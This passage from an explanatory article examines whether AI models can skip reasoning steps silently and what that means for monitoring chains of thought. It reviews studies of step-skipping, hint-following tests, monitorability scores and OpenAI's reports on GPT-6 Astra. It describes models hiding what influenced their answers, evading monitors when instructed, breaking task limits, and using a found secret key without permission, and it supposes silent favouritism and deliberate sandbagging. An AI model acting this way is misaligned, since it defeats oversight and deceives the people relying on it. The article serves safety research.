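The written working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, but the calculation needs fewer than 246 sequential operations because most of the one-digit products don't depend on each other and a model can work them out at the same time. The model also writes the answer one digit at a time, starting with the last, and can use each written digit to work out the next. On GSM8K, where later steps more often need earlier results, removing the working lowered Mistral's accuracy by 17 percentage points and Phi-3's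 by 43.

GPT-2 Small could not multiply two 11-digit numbers without written working. With part of the working removed, it still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as with all of it. This partial working is closer to a normal chain with steps missing, although the missing steps were a block at the beginning rather than individual results scattered through the chain.

Liu and colleagues let the model choose which steps to leave out. They trained Llama 2 on complete solutions with a stated number of steps, asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps, and kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer. They added these to the complete solutions, retrained the model, and repeated the process five times. Finally, they trained a model on the mixture without stating the number of steps, to see whether it would skip steps unprompted.

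In early attempts to skip steps, the model solved only 8% of equations written in unfamiliar symbols with one step fewer and 3% with two fewer. When adding long numbers or following a series of turns, it didn't skip steps until the researchers gave it examples of skipping. By the fifth round, its average number of steps had fallen from 3.2 to 2.4 for the equations and from 2.9 to 1.5 for addition, and it still got at least 99% of familiar problems right.

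The model shortened its solutions for the series of turns only slightly, from 7.0 steps to 6.5, even though this task, like the dial described earlier, has a very shallow solution. Which steps a model learns to skip evidently depends on more than the depth a perfect algorithm would need.

Skipping did not make the model worse on problems harder than those in training. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 52% on the hardest series of turns, and from almost zero to 14% on the easier of two sets of longer additions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wasn't relying on biased shortcuts.

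Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, found a much larger drop in performance when models never saw the steps. They trained small transformers to find the length of the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. Models trained on answers alone got 97% right on lists of the lengths used in training, 4 and 16, but only 14% on lists of 10. Models trained with written steps got 99.5% and 75%. On a path-counting task, answer-only accuracy similarly fell from 83% to 21% on new lengths. This pattern is typical of models that rely on heuristics. A third task, recovering equations from examples, fits the pattern less well because answer-only models got only 39–49% right even on familiar problems.

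Dropping some of the steps at random also hurt accuracy on new problems, possibly because some gaps fell at steps the model couldn't do silently. Liu and colleagues may have gotten different results because they kept only the shortened solutions that had led to correct answers and continued to train their model on complete solutions.

### When training puts the steps back

Matsutani and colleagues compared their Explicit, Composed and Implicit chains on long sequences of additions, subtractions and multiplications. In the main comparison, each step of a Composed or Implicit chain covered two operations, but only the Composed chain named both. The more operations a chain merged into one step, the more training data the models needed to reach the same accuracy. This also held when the researchers rewrote solutions to real mathematics problems.

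Repeating a small set of examples many times improved models trained on Composed chains but worsened those trained on Implicit chains. Matsutani and colleagues suspect that memorisation is the cause. If so, a model that sees only a few examples of a skipped step may memorise the results instead of learning to compute them.

The same study gives some of the clearest evidence that silent errors aren't independent. Models trained on two-operation steps could solve new problems with an even number of operations, including problems much longer than those in training. When the number was odd, leaving one operation over, they did little better than guessing. If each silent step had its own fixed chance of failure, a problem with 33 operations would be about as hard as one with 32. The models may have been able to do the leftover operation but never learned to write a step that contained only one.

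Reinforcement learning then fixed most of this. Matsutani and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers to short problems with an odd number of operations, without showing them how to divide the work. The models began to break merged steps into smaller ones and could solve much longer problems of this kind. This supports the prediction that training for correct answers alone leads a model to write out steps it would otherwise get wrong. But the test favoured that outcome, because these problems couldn't be divided evenly into two-operation steps.

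### What frontier models leave out

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared the reasoning of four recent models whose developers don't publish it. They can't confirm that the text they analysed reflects what the models compute internally. For each solution to a set of 80 competition problems, another model drew up an outline and marked whether each passage worked on a step in the outline or only referred to its result. The last column counts how often the text worked on a step, including returns to the same one and brief checks:

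| Model | Correct | Average output | Outline steps (median) | Work on steps (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.8% | 1,752 tokens | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.3% | 3,925 tokens | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 16,283 tokens | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.3% | 27,851 tokens | 13 | 136 |

Astra reached about as many outline steps as the others but worked on each one far fewer times. Much of the difference in length therefore comes from repeated work and abandoned approaches, which a model can leave out without solving any steps unwritten.

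Each outline comes from the text it describes, so the comparison can't count steps that a model didn't write out. One of Astra's eleven steps could cover as much work as three of Sonnet's. Luo and colleagues found that individual pieces of Astra's reasoning are about as long as those of Sol and Opus, but that Astra writes fewer of them. They conclude that Astra puts fewer intermediate operations into words, rather than just phrasing them more briefly.

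Side-by-side excerpts provide more direct evidence of omission. The last column is one possible count of the operations in sequence that Astra did before writing a result:

| Task | What Astra wrote | What Sol or Opus also wrote | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that 420,261 ÷ 101 = 4,161 | The quotient and "yes" | 416,100 + 4,161 = 420,261 | 3 (multiply by 100, add, compare) |
| Show that a + b + c = 3 from two equations | The factored difference, then the sum | The difference before factoring | 3 (subtract, factor, collect terms) |
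| Count the valence electrons in C₁₂H₁₈O₆ | 48 + 18 + 36 = 102 | 4, 1 and 6 electrons per atom | 2 (recall, multiply) |

None of these gaps is deeper than the two or three operations that strong models can plausibly do without writing them out when the inputs are in the text. But Luo and colleagues chose the excerpts to illustrate the difference between the models, so there might be deeper gaps elsewhere.

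### Whether the missing steps are the shallow ones

A longer example shows both what Astra omits and what it writes. The puzzle asks where six guests were during each hour of a party at which someone was murdered. Astra's text begins by placing Ms. Peacock in the lounge for the first hour and the ballroom for the second, without giving a reason. Getting there takes about three deductions:

1. Colonel Mustard spends the third hour waiting for his dance, so he dances in the fourth.
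2. The ballroom is open only in the second and fourth hours, so Peacock dances in the second.
3. She waits in the lounge before her dance, so she is there in the first hour.

Sol works through the clues one by one and writes out deductions of this kind at length. Astra gives reasons only for some later conclusions. It explains why Mrs. White must be the murderer, adds up the hours that guests spent in the library, and rules out seven rooms to find the eighth. These steps combine many facts, so a mistake is more likely than in following a single clue.

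The last part of the puzzle turns pairs of rooms into letters using semaphore, a code in which the positions of two flags stand for a letter. Before decoding anything, Astra writes out the flag positions for 21 letters. Each of these is a single recalled fact, so depth can't explain why Astra wrote them out, but reliability might, because semaphore is an obscure code. Once the positions are in the text, Astra only has to look up each letter.

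The puzzle better supports the idea that models omit steps they do reliably than the idea that they omit shallow steps, but one puzzle can't establish a rule. The two ideas are hard to tell apart in the arithmetic and algebra excerpts, where the shallow steps are probably also the ones models do reliably.

### Whether a missing step was a silent step

According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted by Luo and colleagues, the model appears to have a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". A lower necessity would mean that Astra can do more steps without writing them out. But a step missing from the chain of thought could still appear in the final answer. Astra's chain of thought for the puzzle ends with a note to include a short explanation of the schedule in that answer.

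The order of the results helps separate these cases. If the chain stops at an equation and the answer solves it, the model has done that work in writing, but in the answer. If the chain uses a result in a later step, the model can't have left the steps leading to that result for the answer. In the running example, a chain that gives 37 and then 296 has already used the 37, so a 3 × 14 = 42 in the final answer would be an explanation added afterwards.

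By this test, Astra had made the deductions about Peacock, or reached their result another way, before it wrote the rest of the schedule. It might have guessed. Her dance could only be in one of two hours, so a guess would be right half the time, and the later clues would then have confirmed it. Some of the reasoning may also have been in text that Luo and colleagues couldn't see.

The shorter excerpts are even harder to interpret. The factored equation follows a common pattern in competition algebra, so Astra could have recognised its form without subtracting and factoring. In another excerpt, Astra writes only "yes" after a division, and nothing later depends on the product 420,261, so the model may have multiplied silently or written "yes" without checking.

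## What the evidence means for monitoring written reasoning

A monitor is a person or second model that reads the chain of thought. Since the chain can omit sub-steps, a monitor's success depends on whether the chain includes the important ones.

### Why long reasoning should reach the text

Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a task is difficult enough, and the case for monitoring builds on this argument. If a harmful plan is that difficult, the model can't complete it without writing some of it down, and a monitor has a chance to read it. This limit applies whatever the model's aims are, so it is more dependable than a model's habit of explaining its reasoning.

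The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, concludes in an issue brief that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that don't. It cites work by Emmons and colleagues and *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, but it can misreport one influence and still contain most of the calculation.

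### The gap at shallow sub-steps

The argument from necessity is about whole tasks. It leaves a gap when you apply it to a single decision:

1. The task as a whole is too deep for one forward pass, so the model has to write down some of its work.
2. One decision within the task takes only an operation or two.
3. The model can make that decision in its activations.
4. The decision therefore doesn't have to appear in the chain.

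Suppose a farming cooperative asks a model to analyse forty years of rainfall, using records from either an airport or a university. The model recalls that the airport moved its rain gauge in 1994, which would make its records inconsistent, so it uses the university's. The analysis takes hundreds of calculations, many of which depend on earlier ones, so the model has to write out intermediate results. But choosing the records takes only two operations, recalling the move and ruling out the airport, so the written reasoning might begin with "Load the university records" and give no reason.

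Every later number depends on that choice. A reader can see which records the model used but not why it chose them. If the model misremembered, and it was the university that moved its gauge, nothing in the chain would reveal the mistake.

The third premise is the least certain. Merin's experiments suggest that models often retrieve a related fact just from reading a name, but Detkov and colleagues found that large open models often failed to chain two recalled facts. Most strong models could therefore plausibly make a choice that rests on one remembered fact without writing it out, but only a few could plausibly do so when the choice rests on three. The argument also supports only a modest conclusion, that the decision might not appear in the written reasoning.

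If a model makes decisions without writing them out and each depends on the one before, the serial depth adds up, and eventually the model has to write down a result. But some decisions are independent. Suppose a model picks suppliers for forty orders and slightly favours one company each time. It can make each choice directly from the order and the preference, so the serial depth is the same for forty orders as for one. The favouritism could cost a lot of money without the model ever needing to write about it.

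### Hints that take work to use

People who trust monitoring more can reply that serious harm usually takes planning, and that researchers have mostly found unfaithful chains on simple tasks. The evidence of unfaithfulness comes largely from tests in which researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong answer and, if the model gives that answer, check whether its chain mentions the hint.

Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run only on Google's Gemini models, this time with 11 models from six families. Simple hints gave the answer, while complex hints encoded it, for example as a sum the model had to work out. Dhoot used 60 graduate-level science questions per model and kept only those it got right in at least two of four attempts without a hint.

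With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it gave the same wrong answer without a hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed one worked it out in writing.

This supports the view that a step shows up in the chain when it takes real computation. Dhoot cautions that the models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to. Inability seems less likely, since nearly all the models could decode such hints in a second test when they had a chain.

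That second test is among the closest we have to measuring a single sub-step in a chain the model writes freely, because decoding the hint is a small problem within the answer to a larger question. Dhoot used five kinds of hint at three levels of difficulty, and measured how much more accurately each model decoded them with a chain than without one. Models differed in which hints they needed a chain to decode. Almost all could solve short elimination puzzles without one, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could not. Most needed a chain to find the remainder when the product of two large numbers is divided by 4, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

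For each kind of hint, the level of difficulty made little difference to accuracy without a chain of thought. For the products, this is what you'd expect from counting depth, because adding digits makes a problem look harder but doesn't make it deeper. The remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 381 × 350, 81 leaves a remainder of 1 and 50 leaves 2, so the product leaves 2.

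Models usually wrote out how they decoded a hint even when they could decode it silently, so being able to do a step silently doesn't mean a model will leave it out. For every combination of model, hint type and difficulty, the chain of thought omitted the hint in less than 30% of the cases where the model followed it. This rate had little or no relation to how much the model needed its chain of thought.

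However, the test could miss sub-steps that a model left out. Another model checked each chain for signs of decoding, such as a table of letters and numbers, an intermediate value or the final remainder, and a chain could contain one of these without the others. Dhoot also points out that the models wrote these steps without having to, so they could stop doing so if developers trained them against a monitor.

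### When harder questions give less revealing chains

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that chains revealed less on harder tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if only depth mattered. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and tested how well a monitor could tell from the chain whether a hint had influenced the answer. On logic puzzles of three sizes, monitorability fell as the puzzles grew. It was also lower for graduate-level science questions than for easier ones.

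The score multiplies how often the monitor catches the behaviour when it is present by how often it correctly reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its second rate is zero.

Dhoot made the hint harder to use, while Xiong and colleagues compared harder and easier questions. A harder question doesn't make a hint harder to use if the hint simply states the answer, and it may even make the model more likely to use the hint. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a problem is too hard for a model, the model relies on the hint without clearly expressing the steps. Taking a stated answer is a very shallow step, even in a deep problem. On this reading, both studies suggest that the depth of the step that uses the hint is what matters, and that the depth of the whole task is a poor guide to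 it.

That reconciliation is an inference, and Xiong and colleagues offer their own explanation only as a hypothesis. But the reconciliation also fits Jia and Mu's finding that models follow planted errors more often on harder tasks. A model can depend more on its written reasoning even when that reasoning shows less of what influenced its answer.

Xiong and colleagues also found that scores tended to rise when the model attended more to the prompt, but not when it attended more to its reasoning while answering. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. A chain might mention the hint, and so score well, even though the model bypassed the chain to reach its answer.

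### What monitorability scores measure

OpenAI has built a broader set of tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations of three types:

- **Intervention:** researchers change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
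- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's written reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

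None of these scores measures how many sub-steps a chain leaves out. Process evaluations come closest because they test particular steps, but a capable monitor can infer a missing step from the steps around it. If the chain for the five-operation calculation goes straight from 37 to 200, a monitor that has read the question can tell that the model should have multiplied by 8 and subtracted 96. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that 296 was in the text or that the model computed it.

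The effect of length is also ambiguous. Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of mentioning a hint each time the hint is relevant. The chance that it mentions the hint at least once is 41% after five opportunities and 88% after twenty. A monitor would therefore do far better on the longer chain, even though the model is no more likely to write out any particular step. Longer chains may also spell out each step more fully, but we can't separate the two effects using a score for the whole chain.

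OpenAI's comparison of model sizes is more suggestive about silent steps. OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of computing power, making the larger ones both deeper and wider, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this takes a "monitorability tax". A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning could happen in its activations. This result is consistent with larger models taking deeper silent steps, but OpenAI didn't measure those steps. It also trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend.

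### More loops in the same model

Looped models allow a more controlled test, because researchers can add depth without changing the parameters. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested two small models from ByteDance's Ouro family on eight tasks. These models normally run their layers four times, and the researchers ran the layers four, six and eight times. The prompt included the right answer as the user's guess in five of the tasks, and a condition that the model should take into account in the other three.

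Monitorability fell on three of the eight tasks, and only when the prompt told the model not to reveal what had influenced its answer. These are the scores for the smaller model under one version of that instruction:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no comparable decline. Changes in chain length or the models' accuracy didn't explain the drops. In the examples Wang and colleagues read, a model with four loops tended to use the user's guess openly as a target. With more loops, it tended to treat the guess as a check on its own reasoning or not mention it.

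Extra depth may therefore make it easier for a model to use a guess without writing about it. Or eight loops, twice the usual number, may simply change how these models behave. Nobody examined activations to check whether the models were now silently doing a step they had previously written out.

Readers also can't infer much about individual runs from the score. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time without the user's guess and 80% of the time with it. The guess is responsible for at least half of the correct answers given with it. If the monitor detects the guess's influence in 30% of all the correct answers given with it, the score is 60% (30% divided by 50%). If it detects the influence in half of them or more, the score is 100%. A perfect score can therefore include runs in which the guess had an unreported effect, and nobody can tell which ones.

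Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Under normal prompts, it scored 81.4% on average, against 67.2–76.9% for the others. This suggests that a looped model isn't necessarily harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that looping improves monitorability, because the models also differ in training and ability.

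### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows the largest reported change in monitorability of any deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements, which come from the evaluations described above and some newer ones.

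Most of the difference comes from Astra's shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produces more chains that are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the evaluations. But Astra generally has to run at a higher reasoning setting to write as much as Sol. With both models at the medium setting, Astra scored lower on almost every evaluation, which is the relevant comparison for someone who runs Astra at that setting.

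On two evaluations, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were long, so length can't explain the difficulty. In these cases, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave a seemingly independent reason for them. A small influence on a choice between answers generally takes little computation, though OpenAI didn't measure how much it took here.

These scores, like the earlier ones, are for whole transcripts, so they don't show how many of Astra's missing steps are silent steps. Astra may be leaving out intermediate results, or it may be repeating itself less, which gives the monitor fewer chances to detect something. Luo and colleagues found signs of both in Astra's solutions to competition problems. Astra's strong results without a chain make silent steps more plausible but don't show that they caused the drop.

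Other results also suggest that longer plans still appear in written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security tasks with an incentive to go beyond what it was allowed to do. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, Astra considered the task's limits in every chain of thought, though it often then broke them. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI saw no evidence that it could conceal its reasoning on tasks that require writing it out.

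OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* says that some of the system card's claims about what Astra can't hide are unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right about whole tasks, a long task can contain decisions that need very little reasoning, and the length of the task doesn't force the model to write those decisions down.

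Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chains of thought. Astra may well behave better, but part of the decrease could come from Astra writing less, to the extent that the monitor relied on those chains. Many of the flagged actions, such as deleting data without permission, should be visible without the chain, which limits the size of this effect.

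### What a monitor can claim

Written reasoning that describes a plan to break the rules is evidence whether the plan is shallow or deep. Finding no such plan is harder to interpret, because the significance of its absence depends on how likely the model would have been to write the plan down if it had one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the misbehaviour takes so much reasoning that the monitor catches it in 95% of the chains where it occurs, a clean chain, meaning one that raises no alarm, lowers the probability of misbehaviour from 10% to about 0.6%. If the misbehaviour takes only a quick decision and the monitor catches it 30% of the time, a clean chain lowers the probability only to about 7%. A clean chain can therefore be reassuring about misbehaviour that needs a lot of reasoning but nearly uninformative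 about misbehaviour that needs little.

The table applies this to several things a monitor might look for:

| What the monitor looks for | Depth of the reasoning | What a clean chain is worth | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan in which each stage depends on the last | Deep | A lot, if the plan is too deep for this model to work out silently | Actions at each stage |
| A remembered fact that settled one choice | Shallow | Little | The source the model used, follow-up questions |
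| A preference that affects many separate choices | Shallow each time | Little | Comparing choices with and without the preferred option |
| Use of a password without permission | Often shallow | Little | Records of the model's actions |
| Deliberately poor work | Varies | Depends on the task | Activations, possibly |

The boundary between deep and shallow sub-steps differs between models. Dhoot concludes that a safety case based on monitoring must be specific to one model, because some models needed a written chain of reasoning to solve a decoding problem that others solved without one. It must also be specific to one kind of content, since models can combine numbers in the text more reliably than facts they have to recall.

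### Evidence from outside the chain

Monitoring a model's actions can catch many of the cases where a quick decision does harm. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read messages without asking permission. Deciding to use a key it has just found takes a model hardly any reasoning, so the written reasoning might not mention the decision, but the tool calls record the key's use.

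According to OpenAI, a monitor that never sees the chain of thought could often catch highly destructive actions. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to catch from actions alone, because deliberately poor work on a research task can look like an honest failure. In the rainfall example, the record shows that the model opened the university's file, but without the reason, a reader can't tell a sound choice from a lucky guess.

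Astra's actions and final answers are easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often mention the hint or opinion it used. A reason missing from the chain may therefore still appear in the answer. But monitors that could see everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, so the extra information in Astra's answers didn't fully make up for what its chains left out.

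A monitor can also ask the model follow-up questions. OpenAI found that questions such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way improved detection, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not its reasoning about the question. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Silent steps add another problem, because the model may no longer have access to its original reason and may make up a plausible one. If asked about the rain gauge, for example, it might cite the 1994 move whether or not the move had influenced its choice.

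Activations could supply the missing reason more directly. A researcher could look for a representation of the airport's move in the activations at the point where the model chose the university's records, then test whether altering that representation changed the choice. So far, researchers have done this mainly in small models, with questions designed for the purpose. A probe also has to look for something in particular, so it could miss an unanticipated problem that a reader of the chain might notice. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

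A model's design can indicate how much reasoning it might do without writing it out. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long serial reasoning, at least until researchers can read activations as well as they can read a chain of thought. According to Fortune, several safety experts worried less about how looping would affect Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and take further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

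Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report the opaque serial depth of their models, perhaps as a multiple of a published model's depth so that they could keep the design secret. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier.

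Redwood Research also suggests a measure that could detect changes from training, which opaque serial depth doesn't capture. Companies would measure how much a new design or training method improves a model's performance, both without a chain of thought and overall. If performance without a chain of thought improves disproportionately, more of the model's reasoning may be moving out of the text. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and regularly let outside experts check their evidence and run their own tests.

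Redwood Research suggests that researchers studying real cases of misbehaviour check how fully the chain spells out the decision and the planning, with particular attention to the largest steps of reasoning that the model didn't write down. A reviewer could compare the chain with the record of actions, find where the model acted on something it had not written, and estimate how many operations each unwritten step contains. Those estimates would describe sub-step depth in ordinary use, which none of the monitorability scores measure.
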